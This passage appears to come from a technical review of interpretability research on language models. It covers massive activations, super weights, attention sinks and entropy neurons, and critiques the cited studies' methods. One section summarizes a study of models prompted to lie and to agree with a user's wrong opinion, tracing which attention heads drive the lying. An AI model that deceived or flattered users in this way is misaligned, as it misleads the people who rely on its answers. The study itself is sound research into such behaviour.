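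The evidence does not rule out neurons with a larger role. Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on an answer, and Shafran, Geiger and Geva selected groups of neurons that matched concepts. Both methods could easily miss a neuron that is active at a single meaningless token, or one that changes the scale of every token's vector. Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand.

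### Directions that turn from layer to layer

A geometry can also change as a token passes through the layers, which raises the question of whether particular neurons cause the change. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied the direction that separates true from false statements in three instruction-tuned models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. At each layer, they subtracted the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones, once with a prompt asking for honest answers and once with a prompt telling the model to lie.

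The two directions were nearly parallel in early layers, perpendicular in the middle layers, and nearly opposite by the late layers. The same happened with the direction that separates left from right when the model had to describe a scene from the viewpoint of a person across a table.

Yang and colleagues call this a rotation, but it need not involve any turning of the cloud. Suppose the difference between true and false statements has two perpendicular parts: a part of length 1 for whether the statement is true, and a part of length g for the answer the model is about to give. Under the honest prompt both parts point the same way for a true statement. Under the lying prompt the answer part changes sign. The cosine between the two directions is then

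cos = (1 − g²) / (1 + g²)

which is 1 when g is 0, 0.6 when g is 0.5, 0 when g is 1, and −0.8 when g is 3. As the model settles on its answer, g grows, and the directions appear to rotate smoothly although each part stays where it was. A single neuron that was active whenever the model was about to answer "True" could in principle supply the whole answer part, since it only has to write along one line.

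To find out which components were responsible, Yang and colleagues ran the model with the honest prompt and replaced the outputs of individual attention heads with their averages under the lying prompt. Replacing most heads made almost no difference, but a handful, concentrated in layers 13 to 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, shifted the model's answers substantially. Replacing the top-ranked heads together reproduced most of the lying prompt's effect on behaviour, and the apparent rotation grew along with it. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen heads did almost nothing.

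Yang and colleagues traced the rotation to a few attention heads but not to any neuron, because they did not replace the outputs of MLPs. They say the rotation and the lying seem to share a cause, but they do not claim that the rotation causes the lying. The heads are probably not the whole explanation, because the two directions began to separate at around layer 9, before the layers that contain most of the influential heads.

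The statistical evidence is weaker than the plots suggest. Yang and colleagues measured rotation as the largest drop in cosine from any early layer to any late one. Random variation alone produces such drops, so they shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data gave a drop as large as the real one. The real drop was significant for lying and for the spatial task (p < 0.0001 for both). For prompts that told the model to agree with a user's wrong opinion, the drop was no larger than chance (p = 0.63), although they present this case as a rotation too in the main text. The hallucination task, which they included because they expected no rotation there, showed a smaller but significant drop (p = 0.0003).

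## How a few neurons create a dominant direction

The neurons behind a verb or the name of a state capital move a few points by a few units. But a neuron that added an extremely long vector to a single token could set the strongest direction of the whole cloud. Massive activations are the main evidence that something like this happens in real language models.

### Extreme values at a few tokens

Timkey and van Schijndel found in 2021 that a few coordinates in GPT-2 take unusually large values. Mingjie Sun, Xinlei Chen, Zico Kolter and Zhuang Liu described far more extreme cases in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). As Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues summarize that work, single coordinates were a thousand to a million times the typical size, mostly at the first token and at delimiters such as periods. The values hardly depended on the text, so they acted like constants built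 into the model.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun et al.) traces how Llama and Qwen models produce massive activations, which occur only in the middle layers, in a few coordinates and at a few tokens. The affected coordinates become large together, in nearly fixed proportions. In Llama 3 8B, they are coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062.

In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second of 32 layers abruptly adds the extreme values, and the MLP in the 31st layer cancels them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. Qwen3 8B follows the same pattern, with the rise in the seventh of 36 layers and the cancellation in the last two. No layer in between has to maintain the values, because the residual stream is a running total. The middle layers add amounts to these coordinates that are two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the values already there.

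Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the end of this cycle differently. In their models, the first token's vector levelled off or shrank somewhat, while the other tokens' vectors grew, starting about halfway through the network. The ratio of their lengths fell from over 1,000 to under 10. Either process ends the first token's dominance, because the norm ratio c depends on both lengths.

### The MLP as a quadratic amplifier

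Sun and colleagues derive the extreme values from the formula for the gated MLP. Let h be a token's normalized vector, gᵢ and uᵢ the two input vectors of neuron i, and vᵢₖ the entry of its output vector for coordinate k. The MLP adds to coordinate k the sum

yₖ = Σᵢ vᵢₖ · SiLU(gᵢ·h) · (uᵢ·h)

The activation function here is SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost nothing: SiLU(5) is 4.97 and SiLU(−5) is −0.03. Sun and colleagues compared the values before and after SiLU for tokens with massive activations in Llama 2 7B, at the layers that create and cancel them, and found almost no difference in direction or length. For those tokens one can therefore drop the function:

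yₖ ≈ Σᵢ vᵢₖ (gᵢ·h)(uᵢ·h) = hᵀ Uₖ h, where Uₖ = Σᵢ vᵢₖ gᵢuᵢᵀ

Since h now appears twice, the output is quadratic in h, so a token with twice as large a component along the relevant direction gets four times the output.

Only the symmetric part of Uₖ, which is Sₖ = ½(Uₖ + Uₖᵀ), affects the result, because hᵀUₖh and hᵀUₖᵀh are the same number. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that it stretches without turning, and an eigenvalue for each that gives the amount of stretching. For most coordinates no eigenvalue of Sₖ stands out. For the coordinates with massive activations, one eigenvalue λₖ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If s is its eigenvector, scaled to length 1, then

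yₖ ≈ λₖ (s·h)² = λₖ d cos² θ

where θ is the angle between the token's vector and s. The second step uses the fact that normalization gives h a length of √d, so that s·h = √d cos θ. The last line of Sun and colleagues' own derivation is λ√d cos θ, which omits the square.

The square makes a large difference. Suppose λₖ is 1 and d is 4,096, as in Llama 2 7B. A random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with s, which gives an output of about 1. A vector with a cosine of 0.5 gives 1,024. Without the square, the second output would be 32.

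The quadratic formula would give the same output for a vector that points in exactly the opposite direction from s. The real MLP doesn't, because the dot product with gᵢ is then negative and SiLU reduces it to nearly zero. The amplifier therefore works only for tokens on the same side as s.

Sun and colleagues also found that the matrices Sₖ of all the affected coordinates have nearly the same main eigenvector, which they call the trigger direction. A token whose representation is close to this direction activates all of these coordinates at once, in proportion to their eigenvalues, which explains the fixed ratios.

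A single neuron would produce the same pattern. The contribution of neuron i to Sₖ is vᵢₖ times ½(gᵢuᵢᵀ + uᵢgᵢᵀ), which has at most two nonzero eigenvalues:

½(gᵢ·uᵢ + ‖gᵢ‖‖uᵢ‖) and ½(gᵢ·uᵢ − ‖gᵢ‖‖uᵢ‖)

If gᵢ and uᵢ are parallel, the second eigenvalue is zero and the neuron has one trigger direction. If they are perpendicular, the two eigenvalues are equal in size and opposite in sign. Sun and colleagues found that the neurons with unusually large output weights to the affected coordinates also have nearly parallel input vectors. For such a neuron, the input direction supplies the shared eigenvector and the output vector supplies the fixed proportions. However, several neurons with the same input direction would fit the measurements equally well, so we cannot tell how many neurons are involved by analyzing the coordinates alone.

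### Why the first token triggers the amplifier

In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. For that token, the attention layer applies the same linear map in every prompt, which moves the token's vector towards the trigger direction. To test whether a token's meaning matters, Sun and colleagues placed every item of a model's vocabulary at the first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens developed massive activations there, and the share was at least 98% in all seven models. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose stored vectors had probably changed little in training. The tokens that developed massive activations at the first position rarely did so later in a text.

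Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, attribute the difference to averaging. A later token receives a weighted average of the contents of many tokens, which reduces variation. For example, the average of four unrelated vectors of length 1 has a length of about 0.5. The first token has nothing to average with, so its vector varies more than any other. In Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues blocked the token at position 10 from attending to anything before it, and this token became a new attention sink. It also became a sink when they increased its vector's deviation from the average. Multiplying the whole vector by the same factor did not produce a sink, so greater length alone is not enough.

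Some models eventually drift into unrelated text when asked to repeat one word, and the way this happens supports this account. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) shows that after many repetitions, the first attention layer gives a repeated token almost the same output as a token standing alone, because an average of identical vectors equals any one of them. In Llama 2, the same neurons that lengthen the first token's vector made the vectors of repeated words about as long. According to Sun and colleagues, delimiters reach the trigger direction in a related way, since periods and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

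Normalization also contributes. In real models, RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which the simple formula omits. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-4B, where massive activations appear at layer 7. At that layer, the first token's values are concentrated in the coordinates with the largest scales, so its vector leaves normalization much longer than the other tokens' vectors. The MLP then amplifies it to hundreds or thousands of times their size. Shi and colleagues conclude that the MLP is the main cause of the massive activations and that normalization regulates their scale. This fits the quadratic formula, because Sun and colleagues fold the learned scales into the input vectors, making them part of the trigger direction.

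Qwen3-4B has no special token to mark the start of a text, so its first token is an ordinary word that differs between prompts. Shi and colleagues found that after layer 7 the first token's vector had nearly the same length and direction for inputs from different tasks, and kept both through the following layers. Since the text varied, the direction must come from the model's weights.

Shi and colleagues describe one such layer in every model they examined, but Sun and colleagues list two MLPs that create massive activations in Qwen2.5 7B, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found several stages in Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M.

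### One weight in one neuron

Li and colleagues identified the neuron responsible in Llama 2 7B, neuron 7890 in layer 1 (counting from 0), by its input vectors, which are among the longest in the layer. Its gate input vector aligned strongly only with the first token, and the neuron barely activated on later ones. Most entries in its output vector are close to zero, but a few are very large, including the one for coordinate 2533.

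In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already found the same neuron and coordinate by another method. They looked for sudden extreme values in the inputs and outputs of each MLP's down-projection, the matrix that holds all the neurons' output vectors. Each entry is one neuron's weight for one coordinate. When a single entry turned an extreme input into an extreme output, they called it a super weight. The super weight of Llama 2 7B connects neuron 7890 to coordinate 2533.

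Setting one super weight to zero in the original Llama 7B, which has about seven billion weights, lowered average accuracy on seven language tests from 70.1% to 35.1%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 5.67 to 1,211 on Wikipedia articles. Removing 7,000 other outlying weights instead, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy only to 69.2% and raised perplexity only to 6.08.

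The number of neurons involved differs between models. The table counts them from the coordinates that Yu and colleagues published.

| Model | Neurons with a super weight | Layers | Coordinates they write to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 13B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| OLMo 1B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 30B | 3 | 3 and 10 | 1 |
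| OLMo 7B | 4 | 1, 2, 7 and 24 | 1 |
| Phi-3 mini | 2 | 2 and 4 | 3 |

Four of the nine models have only one super weight, which belongs to a single neuron. In four others, two to four neurons write to the same coordinate, so each may supply only part of the extreme value. Phi-3 mini has six super weights, the most of the nine, but they belong to two neurons that write to the same three coordinates.

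In Llama 7B, removing the super weight reduced the massive activation by 75%. Whether one direction still dominates afterward depends on how large the activation was originally. Suppose the massive activation accounts for nearly all the length of the huge token in the earlier 1,000-token example. If that token has a length of 10,000, cutting it to 2,500 lowers the guaranteed share of the strongest direction from 91% to 38%. If its length is 100,000, the same 75% cut lowers the share only from 99.9% to 98.4%. The accuracy figures therefore don't show that the super weight alone creates the dominant direction, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the cloud's singular values.

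Yona and colleagues came closer to this test because they switched off whole neurons. They ranked neurons by the length of the vector each adds to the first token, set the highest-ranked ones to zero, and kept those whose removal greatly shortened the extreme vectors. They attribute the extreme length to a single neuron that the first attention layer activates, and report similar patterns in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral. This is direct evidence about individual neurons, but it covers only the length of the vectors, and the selection guaranteed that the chosen neurons would affect it.

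A super weight also affects tokens other than the first. Yu and colleagues removed it and then restored the massive activation to its original value at the layer where it first appears. Accuracy rose from 35% to 50%, which they count as recovering 42% of the loss, but the model should have recovered fully if only that value mattered. The 42% is probably too high. On two of the seven tests, the repaired model's score matches the intact model's to two decimal places, although its perplexity is still 127 times higher. The two scores look like a copying error, and without these tests the recovery is 31%. The rest of the loss must come from what the neuron writes to the same coordinate at other tokens, possibly delimiters with massive activations of their own.

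### A replication with mixed results

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal experiment in ten models. In five of these, they removed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had identified, and all five models collapsed. In OLMo 1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951, and accuracy on a science test with four answer options fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B also fell to about 25%. OLMo 7B's perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but its accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so a model can apparently still choose among fixed answers when it can no longer produce sensible text.

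In the other five models, which included Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 9B, removing two weights had almost no effect on any measure. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon does not apply to all language models. But they chose the weights in these five models by size, whereas Yu and colleagues had chosen theirs by the extreme activations the weights produce, so the two groups of models differ in how the weights were chosen as well as in architecture. Yu and colleagues had already found that the super weight of Llama 7B is not its largest weight. The negative results show that size does not identify super weights, but they leave open whether these five models have any. A fair test would search all ten models for extreme activations and then remove the weights that cause them.

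Another test suggests that super weights are a property of the model and not of particular texts. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia samples through OLMo 1B and found that the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in every sample. These weights lie in layers 1 to 12 of the model's 16, so most of the spikes arise after layer 1, where the two super weights are.

Mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs (experts) and sends each token through only a few of them, show a similar concentration. According to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2026), removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made the model's output repetitive and uninformative. The down-projections of these three experts produce extreme values that become massive activations in the residual stream, and compressing the experts makes attention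 sinks collapse. Each expert contains many neurons, so the result traces the source to a few small MLPs but not to single neurons.

### From one huge token to an attention sink

Normalization shrinks the extreme values before the next layer receives them, but it gives the first token an unusual vector. Suppose two coordinates of a 4,096-dimensional vector are 2,000 and 1,000 and all the others are 1 or −1. RMSNorm reduces the two large coordinates to 57 and 29 and the others to 0.03 or −0.03. Another token with the same two large values and unrelated small ones would have a cosine of 0.999 with this one. Sun and colleagues found this in Llama 2 7B, where the vectors of tokens with massive activations differ before the second layer's MLP and have cosines close to 1 after it.

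This near-constant vector is useful for attention. A head scores each earlier token by the dot product of a query, computed from the current token, and a key, computed from the earlier one. The key of a token with massive activations depends on only a few coordinates, so it is almost the same in every prompt and stays within a one- or two-dimensional subspace of the head's space. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so these heads put most of their attention on the first token by default. In the remaining heads, the queries line up with ordinary keys, and attention depends on the text.

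A head in this default state adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Sun and colleagues therefore interpret attention sinks as a way to switch off a head that has nothing useful to add, as do Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. Massive activations make sinks easier to form but are not essential, since models trained with a different form of normalization can form sinks without them.

Shi and colleagues tested how strongly the first token needs to attract attention. In Qwen3-4B, they weakened the attention sinks without removing them by masking some of the coordinates with the largest normalization scales before the attention step. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 53.8% to 54.3%. The gain is small, but it suggests that sinks can be stronger than the model needs.

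### Removing an MLP's output at the first token

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who proved that one huge token vector must produce a dominant direction, also tested the claim by intervening on Llama 3 8B. They removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token, left the attention output and all other tokens unchanged, and ran the remaining layers normally.

| Measure in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B | Intact model | MLP output removed at the first token |
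|---|---|---|
| Matrix-based entropy of the cloud | 0.02 bits | 0.4 to 0.5 bits |
| Share of heads that treat the first token as a sink | 0.85 to 1.0 | 0 |
| Length of the first token's vector, relative to other tokens | at least 100 times | at most twice |

In the paper, a head counts as a sink if tokens give the first token an average attention weight of at least 0.3. The length factor for the intact model is 10² in the text and 10³ in a figure caption. All three effects appeared together, which is strong evidence that the MLP's output at the first token causes them.

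This experiment removes a whole layer's output at one token, not just one neuron's. The first MLP of Llama 3 8B has about 14,000 neurons, and any number of them could have contributed to the removed vector. The rank of the change doesn't show how many did, because removing a whole MLP's output from a single row changes the cloud by a matrix of rank one, the same rank as a single neuron's term. The super weights and the neurons that Yona and colleagues found in Llama 3 make it likely that only a few neurons were responsible. But none of these studies switched off a single neuron and then measured the cloud's entropy or anisotropy.

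The size of the entropy effect is also unclear, because the units are uncertain. If the entropy is in bits, the strongest direction's share of the total squared length is at least 2 to the power of minus the entropy, which is 98.6% at 0.02 bits and 71% at 0.5 bits. The ablated model would then keep a dominant direction, and the ordinary tokens must supply it. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues label some of their other plots as normalized entropy, which usually means a fraction of the maximum. On that scale, 0.5 would mean that the squared length is spread much more evenly across directions.

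In other models, the dominant direction has several sources. Eliminating the compression required removing the outputs of two MLPs in Qwen2 7B and four in Pythia 410M. Removing only one of these outputs partly reduced it. This is consistent with several neurons in different layers each adding part of the length, as the lists of super weights for Llama 30B and OLMo 7B suggest. In Pythia 410M, progressively lowering a limit on the largest values in the first token's vector raised the entropy and generally weakened the sinks.

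Gemma 7B develops a dominant direction differently. All its token vectors start out very long, which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute to the stored token vectors. The early layers then shorten the other tokens' vectors rather than lengthening the first token's. A single neuron is unlikely to cause this, because it can only write along one line and so could shorten many different vectors only if most of their length lay along that line.

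### The geometry of the other tokens

At the first layer, the intervention on Llama 3 8B changes only the first token's row, so the representations of ordinary tokens stay the same.

Ordinary tokens could also extend along the dominant direction, which would make it part of their geometry. The alignment term α measures how much they do. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that αR, the ordinary tokens' squared length along the first token's line, is small compared with M, the first token's squared length. This doesn't show whether ordinary tokens share the direction, because αR can be small compared with M even when α is large. When M is 1,000 times R, αR is at most a thousandth of M even if all the ordinary tokens lie on the first token's line.

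The comparison of Gemma 7B with and without its special first token suggested that the first token affects the others, and attention gives a stronger reason to think so. When the sinks disappeared in the ablated Llama model, the heads had to spread their attention over tokens with content, and the heads' outputs changed the ordinary tokens' vectors from the second layer on.

The size of this indirect effect in Llama 3 8B is unknown, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues included the first token when they computed the entropy. The entropy would rise from 0.02 to 0.5 even if only the first token's vector became shorter and every other vector stayed the same. Researchers could measure the indirect effect by running the intact and ablated models on the same texts, removing the first token's vector from both sets of representations, and comparing the rest. If they also ablated neuron 7890 of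 Llama 2 7B by itself, they would learn how much the geometry of ordinary tokens depends on one neuron.

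## Neurons that act through normalization

A neuron in the last layer can change the probability of every possible next token without favouring any of them. It writes in a direction that the model's output step gives almost no weight, so it adds almost nothing directly to any token's score. But it makes the representation vector longer, and normalization then shrinks the vector's other components.

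### How a longer vector flattens a prediction

After the last layer, the model normalizes the current token's residual-stream vector and multiplies the result by the unembedding, a matrix with one row uₜ for each token t in the vocabulary. The dot product with uₜ is token t's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(logitₜ) / Σₛ exp(logitₛ)

Suppose the final vector has length 100, and a neuron adds a vector of length 75 at right angles to it and to every row of the unembedding. The final vector's dot products with those rows stay the same, but its length grows to √(100² + 75²) = 125. After normalization, every logit is therefore 100/125 = 0.8 times what it would have been without the neuron. The table shows the effect on four candidates after "He stirred some sugar into his".

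| Next token | Logit without the neuron | Probability | Logit with the neuron | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 4 | 83% | 3.2 | 75% |
| tea | 2 | 11% | 1.6 | 15% |
| milk | 1 | 4% | 0.8 | 7% |
| soup | 0 | 2% | 0 | 3% |

The order of the candidates stays the same, but the prediction is less certain. Its entropy rises from 0.86 to 1.14 bits. (This entropy measures the uncertainty of one prediction and is separate from the matrix-based entropy of a cloud.)

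The effect depends on how far the vector already extends in the unread direction. If the neuron adds 10 units instead of 75, the length rises only from 100 to 100.5 and the logits shrink by 0.5%. But if the vector already extends 75 units in that direction, adding 10 more increases its length from 125 to 131 and shrinks the logits by 4.8%. Adding 10 units in the opposite direction would shorten the vector and enlarge the logits by about as much, so such a neuron can also make a model more confident.

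Rescaling alone never changes the order of the logits, but GPT-2's LayerNorm adds a learned constant vector after rescaling. That vector's contribution to the logits stays fixed, so rescaling can change the order of two tokens whose logits are close.

### Entropy neurons

Katz and Belinkov noticed in 2023 that some neurons in GPT-2's last layer have long output vectors but little effect on the logits. Gurnee and colleagues, who studied neurons that recur across GPT-2 models, called them entropy neurons because raising their activation changed the entropy of the prediction more than doing the same to other neurons. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, then worked out how these neurons act.

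They searched the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 for neurons with a long output vector v and a low value of

LogitVar(v) = variance over all tokens t of (uₜ·v) / (‖uₜ‖ ‖v‖)

A neuron that raises every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one whose effect varies little across the logits has little direct influence on the prediction. Stolfo and colleagues identified six such neurons with long output vectors. They reasoned that these neurons must be useful in some other way, since weight decay would otherwise have shortened the vectors during training.

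To test whether normalization was that other way, they set each neuron's activation to its average and measured the change in loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. They did this twice on 25,600 tokens of web text. The first time, normalization responded to the ablation as usual, which gives the neuron's total effect. The second time, they froze the scale factor at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect. The share that normalization carries is then

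1 − direct effect / total effect

For example, if the ablation changes the loss by 0.05 on average (the total effect) and by 0.01 with the scale frozen (the direct effect), normalization accounts for 80% of the total effect. The direct effect was much smaller than the total effect for the six entropy neurons, but the two did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

A singular value decomposition of the unembedding gives 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream, each with a singular value that measures how much the unembedding scales it. The values drop sharply to near zero at around the 755th, which leaves about a dozen directions with almost no influence on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions an effective null space, and all six entropy neurons write almost entirely into it.

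The same analysis found neurons that write mainly into the least-read directions and act partly through normalization in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models (410 million and 1 billion parameters), Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Normalization accounted for around 80% of these neurons' effect in the smallest GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models, where most of the effect did not pass through normalization.

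The function of these neurons can be seen on repeated text. When a passage occurs twice, some attention heads find the first occurrence and predict the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-2 a random 100-token passage twice in a row. The model's predictions became far more confident on the second pass, and the activations of four of the six neurons changed substantially. Capping one of them, neuron 2378, at its average activation from the first pass lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. On natural text with repeated six-token phrases, the drop was at most 20%. The neuron thus counteracts some of the model's confidence in copying, which slightly raises the loss when the copied token is right and prevents a large loss when it is wrong.

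The neuron responds to the copying heads themselves. When Stolfo and colleagues forced three of these heads to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell close to its level on the first pass.

### Token-frequency neurons

The same study identified a second type of neuron that affects the whole vocabulary, the token-frequency neuron, which acts through the logits instead of the length of the vector. It raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to the log of the token's frequency in the training data. If one token is 1,000 times as common as another, the natural logs of their frequencies differ by 6.9. A neuron that adds 0.1 times each token's log frequency to its logit therefore raises the common token's logit by 0.69 relative to the other's, which doubles the odds in favour of the common token.

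Stolfo and colleagues looked for these neurons by ablating last-layer neurons in Pythia 410M while holding the logits' component along the frequency direction constant. For some neurons, holding that component constant removed much of the ablation's effect. In the smallest GPT-2 and in Pythia 1B, about 60% of the effect ran through the frequency direction for a few neurons.

Neuron 417 in Pythia 410M moves predictions closer to the tokens' overall frequencies, yet its output vector suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that without this neuron, the model would predict common tokens more often than they occur.

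*Emergent Specialization (2025)* reports that a small group of neurons with unusual influence on the loss for rare tokens emerges during training. *No Clustering, No Routing (2025)* finds that rare tokens recruit influential neurons that common tokens do not, and that these neurons do not form separate modules within the layer. A group of neurons thus controls rare tokens. Unlike entropy neurons, neurons that favour some tokens over others can change which token ranks first.

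### Entropy neurons in newer models

The most direct test of the mechanism is to remove normalization. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced division by each token's own scale with division by a fixed average, one normalization step at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. The largest GPT-2's loss rose by only about 0.03 on filtered text.

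In GPT-2 Medium, fixing any of the three strongest entropy neurons at its average value raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the model without normalization. The effect was weaker than in the original in a control model that had the same fine-tuning but kept normalization, so fine-tuning explains part of the decline but not why the effect disappeared. The model without normalization was also more confident, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53, and its probabilities matched its accuracy less well. Baroni and colleagues think the entropy neurons' lost effect explains only part of this, because the rest of the network also has to process inputs whose lengths vary more.

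Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found neurons with the same two signatures, low LogitVar and output in the least-read directions, in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-1.5 and Pythia 1.4B. But in Llama 3 8B these neurons have shorter output vectors than other neurons, so searching for long output vectors, as the original study did, would miss them. The boundary of the null space is also partly a choice. In the smallest GPT-2, Tighidet and colleagues count 40 directions, while Stolfo and colleagues used 12.

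They tested the neurons on prompts that contradict what the model knows, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and recorded whether the model repeated the false statement, gave the answer it had learned, or did neither. Setting the selected neurons to their average activations changed the kind of answer in only 0.1 to 1.0% of prompts across models. This exceeded the effect of 99% of random neuron sets in Llama 3 8B and Phi-1.5, and of slightly over 90% in Mistral 7B and Pythia 1.4B. Most often, the model switched to copying the false statement. In Llama 3 8B, 6.2% of the answers that had matched neither source became copies, compared with 0.2% for random sets.

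These small changes show that the neurons do more than rescale the logits. Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's most probable token, and the selected neurons are in the last layer, so only the final normalization and the unembedding come after them. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B use RMSNorm, which adds no constant, so rescaling alone can't change which logit is largest. The changed answers must come from the neurons' small direct effects on the logits. These effects can grow large, as when they held the same neurons near the top of their usual range and the kind of answer changed in 99.5% of prompts in Llama 3 8B, but in only 1.0% in Phi-1.5.

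The mechanism also appears in sparse autoencoder features. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined features near the end of Gemma 2 2B. A few lie partly in the ten least-read directions, and removing one of these changed the entropy of the predictions far more than removing random features did. Freezing the normalization scale shrank the change. Some features in the same directions had almost no effect on entropy, so lying in these directions is not enough to produce a large effect.

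Entropy neurons seem to persist through post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs (2025)* reports that the base and post-trained versions of a model have largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, and concludes that these neurons cannot explain why the two versions differ in confidence. That conclusion is too strong, because even neurons with identical weights can be more active in one version than in the other.

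### How unread the directions are

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, questions the idea that these directions have little direct influence. In seven Pythia models, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, Xu replaced the final vector's component along the smallest 5% of singular directions with its average over other texts. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length along random directions. Xu froze the scale factor, so the effects could not come from normalization.

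The changes along the least-read directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much.

A prediction depends mostly on the few most probable tokens. Suppose "coffee" has a logit of 4.0 and "tea" 3.9. Lowering "coffee" by 0.1 and raising "tea" by 0.1 reverses their order, even if the other 50,000 logits stay the same. The same change to two very improbable tokens would barely affect the prediction. Xu found that the least-read directions carry a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates.

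The effect varied a lot from text to text. The total change in the prediction was larger than for random directions in only 47 to 68% of the texts, depending on the model, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss.

Xu did not test entropy neurons, and the 5% band is wider than the null space in the earlier studies. In Llama 3.1 8B the band covers about 200 directions, compared with the 96 that Tighidet and colleagues count in Llama 3 8B. Still, Xu's result is consistent with theirs, and it could explain why normalization accounted for only 30 to 40% of the neurons' effect in the Pythia models. A neuron that writes in these directions may rescale all the logits and also change which of the top two is larger when they are close.

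### Angles against lengths

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, seem to contradict the work on entropy neurons, because they find that a vector's direction governs which token the model predicts and that its length does not. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B 144 questions of the form "Four months from June is". They then tried to shift each answer to a different month by changing the last token's vector in one of two ways:

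- They replaced its direction with the average direction for questions that the model answers with the other month, and kept its length.
- They rescaled it to the average length for those questions, and kept its direction.

Changing a vector's direction shifted the model's preference in roughly the last third of the layers, while changing its length had no such effect at any layer. On Wikipedia text, the angle between two tokens' vectors in late layers tracked how much their predictions differed, but the ordinary distance between the vectors did not.

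The two findings mostly concern different questions. Haim and McNamee asked which month the model prefers, and multiplying all the logits by a common factor cannot change that. They describe length as an inverse temperature, a factor that makes the prediction sharper or flatter, and entropy neurons are supposed to control that sharpness.

Their experiment could not have detected an entropy neuron in any case. Rescaling the whole vector just before the final normalization has no effect, because normalization undoes it. An entropy neuron lengthens the vector in only one direction. In the example above, this turns the vector by 37 degrees, since the cosine between the old and new vectors is 0.8. By Haim and McNamee's definitions this is a change of direction, but the predicted token stays the same.

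Their conclusion therefore needs a qualification. The unembedding reads only part of the vector. The direction of that part determines the predicted token, and its length after normalization determines the model's confidence. Testing entropy neurons by their method would require lengthening the vector only along the directions the unembedding doesn't read.

### What rescaling does to the cloud

Suppose the parts of two tokens' vectors that the unembedding reads both have length 100 and are 60 degrees apart, so the distance between them is 100. If the neuron from the first example is active only at the first token, that token's part shrinks to length 80 and the distance falls to 92. If the neuron is active at both tokens, both parts shrink to 80 and the distance falls to 80. The angle is 60 degrees in all three cases. Within the part that the unembedding reads, the neuron therefore changes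 the lengths of the vectors at tokens where it is active, and with them some distances, but no angles.

When the neuron adds the same 75 units to both tokens, however, the angle between their full vectors falls from 60 to 47 degrees. If it did so at every token, 36% of the cloud's squared length would lie along its output direction. A measure such as anisotropy could then show a dominant direction that has almost no direct effect on the logits. None of these studies measured how much of the cloud a real entropy neuron accounts for.

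Stolfo and colleagues limited their search to the last layer, after which only the unembedding reads the residual stream. After an earlier layer, many attention heads and neurons also read it, so a neuron there could act purely by rescaling only if it wrote in a direction that none of them read.

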